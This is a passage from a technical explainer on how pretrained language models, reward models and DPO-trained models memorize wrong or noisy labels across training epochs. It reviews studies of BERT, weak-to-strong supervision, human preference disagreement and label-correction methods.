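- Memorization comes last. BERT fits the wrong labels, and its validation score falls.

During the settling phase, BERT matched the wrong labels less often than random guessing would, so the memorized fraction M was close to zero. With 30% noise, the validation score on this plateau was only 0.9% lower than without noise. The plateau was shorter at higher noise levels, but it still made the exact stopping point less important than in the MNIST runs, where test accuracy peaked and then declined. M later rose in steps, which Tänzer and colleagues attribute to repeated training on the same examples. We would expect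 this if BERT had to memorize each wrong label individually.

Pretraining causes the plateau, at least in BERT. The same architecture with random starting weights had no plateau, and its fit to the wrong labels improved continuously. It also forgot more of the training examples it had learned, misclassifying 10% of them at some later point, compared with 3% for the pretrained version. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later pretrained language models, went through the same three phases as BERT.

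But an image network pretrained on ImageNet began memorizing noisy CIFAR-10 labels immediately, so pretraining does not always produce a plateau. The task may also matter. Unlike a photograph in CIFAR-10, a name can appear in many sentences, usually with the correct label, so BERT can fit a wrong label in one sentence only by using details of that sentence.

The plateau also makes wrong labels easy to find. After four epochs, Tänzer and colleagues split the training examples into low-loss and high-loss groups. Treating the high-loss group as mislabeled identified the wrong labels with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94.0% at 10% noise and 97.9% at 50%.

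This method works only if it is applied before the model memorizes the wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned three newer language models, including Qwen3-1.7B, on text with about 40% wrong labels. Once the models had fitted those labels, the loss separated wrong labels from right ones little better than guessing. A new score, based on which weights training on each example would change most, reached an average AUC of 0.72 on text, compared with 0.95 on images.

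Tests with random label errors may also overstate how well pretrained models tolerate wrong labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which BERT coped well with synthetic noise but did much worse with realistic, instance-dependent errors. Its own experiments show that even random flips can do serious damage. In a two-class sentiment task, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B by 0.6 to 3.7 percentage points. With 40% flipped, Llama-2 fell from 94.1% to 85.1% and Qwen2 from 94.4% to 57.7%. These are final scores, so they don't show whether the models were more accurate earlier in training.

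### Learning a weaker model's mistakes

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models to label data for larger ones, to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's predictions for other examples. All the models came from the GPT-4 family. The tasks were 22 text classification problems, chess puzzles and reward modeling, in which a model learns to predict which of two responses a person preferred.

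They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the large model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. But when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first, then started to fall well before the end of the first epoch. When the two were closer in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training.

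In reward modeling, where training lasted one epoch, stopping at the peak instead of training to the end would typically have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points, a substantial gain given that students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. On the text classification tasks, where training lasted up to two epochs, it would have added about 15 points, equivalent to 4.5 points of accuracy in the example above. These gains may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true peak.

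Stopping at the peak requires correct labels, which are not available if the supervisor is the only source of labels. On the text tasks, choosing the stopping point with held-out labels from the same supervisor gave a PGR about 10 points lower than choosing it with correct labels. As in the dark-dog example, copying the supervisor's mistakes raises a model's score on such labels.

#### Why the peak can come within one epoch

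A student model can't memorize a randomly flipped label before training on that example, but it can learn a systematic mistake from other examples. Suppose a weak model labels 10,000 movie reviews and incorrectly labels all 1,000 sarcastic ones as positive. Halfway through the first epoch, the student has trained on about 500 of the sarcastic reviews and may already have learned to call such reviews positive. If so, it will match the wrong labels on the other 500 before training on them, and it will make the same mistake on new sarcastic reviews.

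More data therefore makes the true pattern easier to learn when labels are flipped at random, but when the supervisor makes systematic mistakes, more data makes those easier to learn too. In that case, a student with unlimited data would learn to copy its supervisor perfectly.

Burns and colleagues compared kinds of error by creating several sets of labels with the same error rate as a weak model's. When the errors came from the weak model, students often improved at first and later learned the errors. When the wrong labels were on the longest texts, an easy pattern to learn, students learned the errors much faster. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training.

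The size of the gap between student and supervisor probably matters because a large model has already learned much of what the task requires during pretraining. A small number of labels can be enough to bring its accuracy to a peak early in fine-tuning. It can then lose more accuracy by copying a much weaker supervisor than by copying one that is nearly as good. Even so, at the end of training, larger students' predictions matched their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students' did.

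Burns and colleagues also tried a loss that, like early-learning regularization, strengthens the model's own predictions. Each example's target mixed the supervisor's label with the student's current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For large gaps between supervisor and student, it also reduced the advantage of using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training, from about 15 points to 5.

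Later theory reproduces the early success of these students. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied inputs that contain an easy signal, a hard signal or both. The weak model is linear and can only guess when the hard signal appears alone. But it can use the easy signal to label inputs that contain both, and the strong model can learn the hard signal from those. They prove that with enough data, the strong model gets close to zero test error while still disagreeing with many of the weak labels. In their experiments, training until the loss reached zero brought test error back near the weak model's. They did not prove that this rise occurs, and since they trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset, memorizing individual examples could also have contributed to it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from bounds on the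 student's error, that too much training on weak labels is harmful.

### How many exposures a large model needs

Even when a wrong label follows no pattern, a large pretrained model may need to see it only a few times. Under plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η, one step on an example changes the score of its given label by about

η × pull × ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient of that score with respect to the weights. Suppose the score has to rise by 4 before the model predicts the wrong label. If each exposure raises it by 0.05, this takes 80 exposures, but if each raises it by 2, it takes only two.

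The squared length ‖g‖² sums contributions from all the weights, so it can be much larger in a model with billions of them. Pretraining also gives a model detailed features that distinguish one text from another, which makes it easier to change the prediction for a single example. A lower learning rate partly offsets these effects, but it may only delay memorization.

Most measurements of how quickly large models memorize instead test whether the model can reproduce a training text word for word. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 1 billion weights needed about 64 exposures for substantial recall, one with 3 billion needed about 32, and one with 8 billion needed about 16. The paper extrapolates that a model with 70 billion weights would need two or three. A power law through the smallest and largest of the three models gives about four.

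Measurements on models of that size roughly agree. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), Llama models with 70 billion weights memorized about 5% of documents in a single pass. After six passes, Llama 2 had memorized 47% and Llama 3.1 67%. A model with 405 billion weights memorized more slowly, probably because the researchers used the same training settings for all sizes.

*How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) found that a code model had memorized 55% of the test samples after one epoch of fine-tuning and 61% after three. From the second epoch on, smaller models memorized more than larger ones. Before any fine-tuning, one model could already reproduce 120 of 917 samples, mostly software licenses, because it had memorized them during pretraining. The number of fine-tuning epochs can therefore understate how often a model has been trained on a text.

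Word-for-word recall of text is only a rough guide to how quickly models memorize wrong labels. A wrong label may take more exposures to memorize than an ordinary sentence because it contradicts what the model would otherwise predict, but it is also much shorter than a passage of text, which may make it easier to memorize.

The table compares how soon wrong labels took hold in different experiments.

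| Experiment | Starting weights | When wrong labels took hold |
|---|---|---|
| Baygorrea and Gomes, MNIST | Random | M reached 10% around epochs 10–12 and 50% around epochs 18–23 |
| Kubo and colleagues, largest network, CIFAR-10 | Random | The network began fitting wrong labels around epoch 100 |
| Tänzer and colleagues, BERT on news text | Pretrained | Memorization began after epoch 4 |
| Burns and colleagues, much larger student | Pretrained | Accuracy often fell within the first epoch |

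These experiments also differ in their data, learning rates and kinds of error, so the table does not isolate the effect of pretraining. The comparison between the two versions of BERT isolates it much better.

An epoch is also a poor unit for comparing training on datasets of different sizes, because a model trains on each example once per epoch, but a pattern shared by a fixed fraction of examples comes up more often in a larger dataset. If 1% of examples share a labeling mistake, the model trains on that mistake 100 times per epoch in a dataset of 10,000 examples and 10,000 times in a dataset of a million. A rule such as "stop after three epochs" could therefore work for the smaller dataset but be too late for the larger one.

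### Separate curves for clean and mislabeled examples

Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can show the usual order clearly. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained one from random weights to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5% of the training problems. By step 4,000, it gave the true answer to nearly all the mislabeled problems. After step 5,000, it began to memorize the wrong answers and eventually fitted almost all of them. Accuracy on new problems was nearly perfect at the end, so memorization did little harm. The network still computed the true sums in its middle layers before producing the memorized answers.

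In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, networks instead fitted wrong answers to arithmetic problems first. The way the numbers are written may explain the difference. Du and colleagues entered numbers digit by digit, so many problems shared digits and could reinforce one another, unlike problems with the same answer in the modular addition task.

The closest comparison for a larger pretrained model comes from reinforcement learning. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems, half of them labeled with wrong answers. The model wrote several solutions to each problem and received a reward for those that matched the given answer. Early in training, its most common answer became more accurate at about the same rate on clean and mislabeled problems. Later, accuracy kept improving on the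 clean problems but lagged on the mislabeled ones. These curves measure agreement with the true answer, so they resemble the retained fraction R and do not show how many wrong answers the model had learned.

Wrong labels also work differently in this kind of training. With cross-entropy, a wrong label pulls on the weights even if the model gives it almost no probability. Here, each solution's influence depends on how its reward compares with the average for that problem:

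(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If none of the model's eight solutions matches the wrong answer, all the rewards are zero and the problem has no effect on training. If two match, those two get a value of about +1.7 and the other six get −0.6, so training makes the wrong answer more likely. A wrong answer therefore harms the model only if the model sometimes produces it, although a wrong answer that the model never produces still wastes a training problem.

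Yang and colleagues explain the early improvement with much the same arithmetic as in the example with 80 clean and 20 mislabeled labels. If p is the noise rate, the net push toward the correct answer on a mislabeled problem is

γ(1 − p)C − pW

where C and W are the average strengths of the clean and mislabeled updates, and γ measures how much training on one problem helps with another. If C and W are equal and γ is 0.5, the push favors the correct answer as long as fewer than a third of the labels are wrong. The proof also assumes that the model initially finds the correct answer more likely than the wrong one.

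A model can learn wrong answers almost as quickly as correct ones if the wrong answers are ones it already tends to give. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% noise, test performance in most settings stayed close to what it was with correct answers. But a Llama model fitted the wrong answers to math problems almost as quickly as the right ones, and its training rewards were nearly the same at every noise level.

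None of these language-model experiments reports a second descent in test error, but most of the runs were short. Burns and colleagues trained for at most five epochs. In longer runs, measuring only the loss can also be misleading. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a language model's test perplexity, which rises with its loss, climbed to 16 over 20 epochs while test accuracy stayed above 70%.

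Pretrained image networks give a better idea of how long a test might take. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one on the human labels of CIFAR-10N Worst. After two epochs, its predictions differed from 39.5% of the given labels, almost exactly the sample's noise rate of 39.4%. If it had fitted 97% of the clean examples by then, M would have been only about 4%. After 40 epochs, it had memorized at least 99% of the wrong labels, and its test accuracy was 72.1%. Retraining without the labels that the new score had flagged gave a test accuracy of 89.1%. In the experiment by Iwase and colleagues, which also started from a pretrained image network, test error began its second descent only at epoch 41.

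## Reward models trained repeatedly on the same human comparisons

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, which gives a preference pair. A reward model, usually a pretrained language model fine-tuned on many such pairs, learns to score responses. Developers then train the main language model to produce responses that score higher, so mistakes in the reward model can carry over into the main model's behavior.

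Reward models start from pretrained weights, so we expect them to memorize labels after only a few passes. In human comparisons, a label that most people would disagree with may still be someone's honest preference, a complication that is rare when labeling photographs.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

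P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

The loss on a pair is −log σ(g), where g is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. This is cross-entropy with two classes, so the gradient with respect to g has magnitude 1 − σ(g), which shrinks as g grows but never reaches zero.

Suppose that for many pairs, 70% of people prefer response A and 30% prefer B. The gradients from these opposing labels cancel on average when the model gives A a probability of 0.7, which requires scoring A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The expected loss is then 0.61, not much lower than the 0.69 from giving every pair even odds.

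Usually only one person labels each pair. A flexible model can then fit each label using the details of its pair, which drives the training loss toward zero. On 30% of these pairs, its ranking is the opposite of the majority's. The table compares this model with two whose rankings always match the majority's.

| Model | Training loss | Pairs ranked with the majority | Loss on a second person's labels |
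|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.85 toward the majority's choice | 0.61 | 100% | 0.61 |
| Gap of 5 toward the majority's choice | 1.51 | 100% | 1.51 |
| Gap of 5 toward each training label | 0.01 | 70% | 2.11 |

The memorizing model agrees with the second person on 58% of pairs, compared with 70% for the other two models. The middle row again shows that overconfidence can raise the loss without changing any rankings.

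### Disagreement and error

Someone who picks B in this example may have misread the prompt or may prefer B. The label pushes the scores in the same direction either way. Correcting a misreading makes the data more accurate, but reversing every genuine vote for B would make 70% support for A look unanimous, and the loss would then favor an ever larger gap between the two scores.

Estimates of how often people agree when comparing responses vary. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while those in a separate group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites about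 63% agreement between researchers at Anthropic and the company's crowd workers.

These figures do not determine the noise rate. If the same share of people sided with the majority on every pair, an agreement rate of 72.6% would imply a share of about 84%, so 16% of labels would go against the majority. But the agreement rate would be about the same if everyone agreed on 45% of pairs and picked at random on the rest. The randomly labeled pairs would have no majority to contradict, so none of their labels would be wrong, although a model could still memorize them. Some real pairs look like this. In one from Wang and colleagues' data, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses just ask what kind the user wants.

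A single label also says little about whether it is a mistake. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider someone who knows the true gap g and has to decide whether a label was reversed, when both possibilities are equally likely beforehand. They prove that the lowest possible chance of a wrong decision is

1 / (1 + exp(|g|))

At a gap of 0.85, 30% of people disagree with the majority about which response is better. The gap has to reach 4.6 for that share to fall to 1%. Filters for wrong labels can therefore work well on obvious choices but not on close ones.

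### One epoch or sixteen

In *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model with 111 billion weights, Cohere reports that its reward models memorized heavily and that their performance collapsed in a second pass through the same data. The section on reward models gives no training curve or accuracy figures.

In response, Cohere split the training into two stages. The first ran for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, which a group of reward models had relabeled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality pairs, with much smaller batches and a peak learning rate less than a tenth as high. Cohere does not say how many epochs the second stage lasted.

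Both stages used soft labels, which are probabilities instead of a plain choice between two responses. If t is the target probability for response A and g is now r(A) − r(B), the loss is

−t log σ(g) − (1 − t) log σ(−g)

and it is lowest at a gap of ln(t/(1 − t)). In the second stage, the most trusted pairs had a target of 0.999, which corresponds to a gap of 6.9, and trusted ties had a target of 0.5, which corresponds to no gap. Other targets came from the strength of people's preferences or from groups of reward models. When the models contradicted the human label, Cohere moved the pair to the first stage.

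Soft labels limit the damage from memorization because training stops changing the gap between two responses' scores once it matches the target. In the 70/30 example, a model that fitted a target of 0.7 on every pair would still rank every pair as the majority does. This depends on good targets. Relabeling by other reward models can overwrite a minority preference as easily as a mistake, and can pass on errors the models share.

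OpenAI had run into overfitting even earlier in training. Its labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, with each response in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, since it could train on the same response in up to eight separate steps. They then put all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step, which stopped the overfitting and improved validation loss and accuracy.

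One mistake in a ranking can also mislabel several pairs. If a labeler puts the best of nine responses last, eight of the 36 labels are wrong. As with the sarcastic reviews, the model can learn the mistake from a few of these labels and apply it to the rest.

The final InstructGPT reward model was trained for one epoch. Training for more epochs quickly worsened validation loss, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

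OpenAI, by contrast, trained its supervised fine-tuning models, which learn to imitate responses written by people, for 16 epochs, even though their validation loss started to rise after the first. Longer training still improved their reward model scores and their ratings from people. OpenAI fine-tuned the models that went on to reinforcement learning separately, for only two epochs.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same pattern in models trained on long worked solutions. Validation loss rose with more epochs, but accuracy on reasoning problems kept improving. This may be partly because the models learned to finish their answers, completing 24% of them after one epoch and about 89% after 32. Repeating imitation data can therefore help even when validation loss gets worse, but this doesn't show that repeating comparison data would help.

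Some reward models lose little or no accuracy on held-out pairs when trained repeatedly on the same comparisons. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that training reward models for five epochs did not significantly reduce their accuracy on held-out pairs, although its main experiments used models trained for only one or two. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports a modest decline between the first and third epochs, with validation accuracy falling from 65% to 63% on one dataset and from 72% to 69% on another.

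Model size may explain some of the difference, because larger models generally need fewer exposures to memorize a text. Verhoeven and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights, while Cohere trained its reward models from versions of Command A, which is larger. Verhoeven and colleagues also adjusted only about 2% as many numbers as their model has weights, a method that tends to reduce memorization.

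Stopping rules such as Label Wave compare predictions from one epoch to the next, so they detect the peak too late if accuracy peaks during or just after the first epoch, as it did when Burns and colleagues trained reward models on a weaker model's labels. Developers can instead check held-out accuracy several times per epoch.

### Which pairs reward models memorize

Verhoeven and colleagues also measured which pairs their models memorized. They drew 25 subsets of each dataset and trained one reward model on each. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. For each pair, they calculated

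counterfactual memorization = (average probability of the given label when the pair was in the training data) − (the same average when it was not)

If models trained on a pair gave its label a probability of 95%, and models not trained on it gave 60%, the value would be 0.35. The datasets were PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs, and Community Alignment, with about 137,000. Each subset included either all of a person's comparisons or none, so that models could not learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out pair.

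Unlike the memorized fraction M, this measure can be computed without knowing which labels are wrong. A correct label on an unusual pair can have a high value, and so can a label that reflects a minority preference.

The models memorized mainly pairs that looked easy because people strongly preferred one response. Training on such a pair greatly increased the probability the model gave its label, but on held-out pairs the models did not predict strong preferences much better than weak ones. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that this wastes the model's capacity, and that it should ideally use general rules for obvious choices and memorize only subtle or controversial ones.

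Part of this result may come from the training method, because the loss for PRISM included an extra term based on the strength of each preference. Strength in PRISM also came from the scores of the person who made the choice, and other people may not share that person's strong opinions. But strong preferences also predicted memorization in Community Alignment, where the researchers estimated strength from other people's choices.

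Other findings resemble the earlier case of the hairless dog, whose correct label runs against the general pattern. The reward models tended to favor long responses and responses that did what the user asked, and they needed more memorization for pairs in which a person had chosen a short answer or a refusal. In PRISM, where the responses came from 21 language models, the reward models also learned to prefer the style of some language models, and memorized cases where a person had chosen a response from a less popular language model.

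These measurements come from the end of the third epoch, so they do not show which pairs the models fitted first. But the training loss dropped sharply after each epoch, much as BERT's fit to wrong labels improved in steps, which suggests that the models had memorized individual pairs from earlier epochs.

### Do wrong labels cause the overfitting?

Experiments so far show that repeated passes over the same comparisons can make a reward model worse on new ones, but they do not establish that wrong labels are the cause. A model can also overfit correct labels by memorizing individual responses or becoming too confident. To separate these explanations, researchers need to change the labels and see whether the overfitting changes.

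#### Removing or flipping suspect labels

Wang and colleagues came closest to doing this with human labels. They used Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 comparisons and held out 10% for validation. Training and validation accuracy both rose during the first epoch. After that, training accuracy kept rising while validation accuracy stalled or declined. In their main comparison, the standard reward model peaked at about 4,500 steps, just before the end of the first epoch.

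To find suspect labels, researchers trained ten reward models on the same pairs of responses in different orders, then averaged the models' score gaps for each pair. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average gap contradicted the given label, even though all ten models had trained on it. They also used GPT-4 to label the validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps in favor of that label, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps against it.

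They also trained new models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the most suspect labels did worse than guessing on validation pairs, and flipping those labels made the models much better. Models trained on the next two tenths, where the gaps were near zero, were about 50% accurate.

When Wang and colleagues trained only on pairs whose labels the ten models strongly supported, validation accuracy no longer fell as training continued. This is the best evidence from human comparisons that wrong labels contribute to the decline. But the filter also removed close calls and correct labels that were hard to predict, and the earlier experiment in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* suggests that difficult pairs may do harm even when their labels are right. A better control would remove equally difficult pairs whose labels are known to be right.

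Another of their results suggests that wrong labels are not the only cause of overfitting. When a model trained only on the tenth of the comparisons with the strongest support, which should contain the fewest mistakes, its training loss quickly approached zero while its validation loss rose. Label smoothing, which replaces a target of 1 with a slightly lower one, slowed the fall in training loss and improved accuracy. The model had apparently relied on superficial patterns in comparisons where the better response was obvious.

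#### Adding wrong labels to HelpSteer2

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, adding errors to the existing labels in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated one response against another on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model for five epochs on about 8,700 pairs. They replaced the plain Bradley–Terry loss with one that also learns how large a score gap corresponds to each level.

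Two kinds of noise corrupted the labels. Random noise replaced a label with any of the seven levels, and shift noise moved it up or down by one. A random replacement reverses a preference only three times in seven, since it can also produce a tie or leave the same response preferred. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two collections of test comparisons.

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed by random noise | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, random | RewardBench, shift | RM-Bench, shift |
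|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% | 82.8% | 67.3% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% | 82.9% | 66.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% | 80.8% | 65.5% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% | 84.6% | 64.7% |

Shift noise moves a label by one level, so it can never reverse a preference. At most it turns a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference. It did little harm, which Afsharrad and colleagues present as evidence of robustness, but the results for random noise are more relevant to mistakes about which response is better. Accuracy fell substantially once random noise had replaced half the labels.

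Even so, memorization may not be why the reward model did worse. When all the labels were random, performance on the training data barely improved over five epochs, so the model had not memorized them. Image networks can fit random labels completely, but usually after many more passes over the data. At lower noise rates, the reward model may have done worse simply because fewer labels carried useful information. Comparing accuracy after one epoch and after five would show whether repeated training made the wrong labels more harmful, but the table has only final scores.

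### Direct preference optimization on flipped labels

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces the score of a response with

β log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

where β is a constant, and then uses the Bradley–Terry loss. Training therefore makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones. As *PLC-DPO* (2026) points out, a reversed label then pushes the language model itself in the wrong direction.

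Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights for two epochs on 19,852 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. They give results after each epoch. A separate reward model compared the fine-tuned model's responses with those of a model trained by DPO for two epochs on the original labels. Accuracy in the table is the share of held-out pairs, with unflipped labels, that the fine-tuned model ranked correctly. All figures are averages over three runs.

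| Labels flipped | Win rate, epoch 1 | Win rate, epoch 2 | Accuracy, epoch 1 | Accuracy, epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.7% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 33.6% | 45.9% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 41.7% | 65.7% | 64.8% |
| 30% | 26.4% | 34.5% | 65.9% | 65.3% |

A second epoch improved the win rate at every flip rate, but accuracy rose only without added flips, by 2.0 percentage points. It stayed the same at a 10% flip rate and fell by 0.9 and 0.6 points at the two highest rates. Since the datasets differed only in their flips, this is fairly direct evidence that wrong labels can cancel the accuracy benefit of a second epoch. The declines are small, though, compared with the collapse that Cohere describes.

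Flipped labels partly cancel correct ones, which may explain why the two measures disagree. As in the linear classifier on two clusters, flipping a share p of labels multiplies the initial push toward the better response by 1 − 2p, which is 0.4 at 30% flips. The model still moves in the right direction, so it ranks pairs almost as well, but it does not move as far. A second epoch moves it further, which can improve its responses even while it starts to fit some wrong labels.

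Random flips are also easier to handle than flips that follow a pattern. In simulations with a linear scoring rule, Luo and colleagues found that random flips mostly shrank the learned gaps between scores. Flips tied to an irrelevant feature could also change which responses scored higher, and at a flip rate of 40%, no method recovered the true ranking rule. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested language models with flips that depended on the pair being compared. DPO and a related method, SimPO, got worse quickly as the flip rate rose, while a method that also estimated each pair's chance of being flipped was the most robust.

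Several methods try to correct for wrong labels during DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, adjusting the loss for the known flip rate raised the win rate after two epochs from 34.5% to 40.0%. Label smoothing lowered the win rate to 29.9%, although it gave the highest accuracy on held-out pairs. Smoothing had helped the reward models of Wang and colleagues, so a method that works for reward models may not work for DPO.

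Luo and colleagues' method reduces the weight of labels that the model strongly contradicts, and can reverse their effect entirely. Its win rate stayed between 53% and 55% at every flip rate, yet it flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at most half of its flags were right. The method in *PLC-DPO* estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie. It achieved nearly the same win rates, even though its corrections fell about equally on flipped and unflipped pairs. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped, so their high win rates are weak evidence that they found the wrong labels. Accuracy on held-out pairs was lower than with ordinary DPO at most flip rates.

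### The missing second descent

None of these studies reports a second descent in test error for a reward model or for DPO. Verhoeven and colleagues did the longest runs, training five of their reward models for ten epochs. The training loss kept dropping after each epoch, but they note that longer runs had substantially worse validation scores.

Ten epochs may be too few to see a recovery, since even the pretrained image network in Iwase and colleagues' experiment needed about 40. Developers have little reason to train a reward model that long when its validation accuracy peaks after one epoch, so the later part of the curve is largely unexplored.
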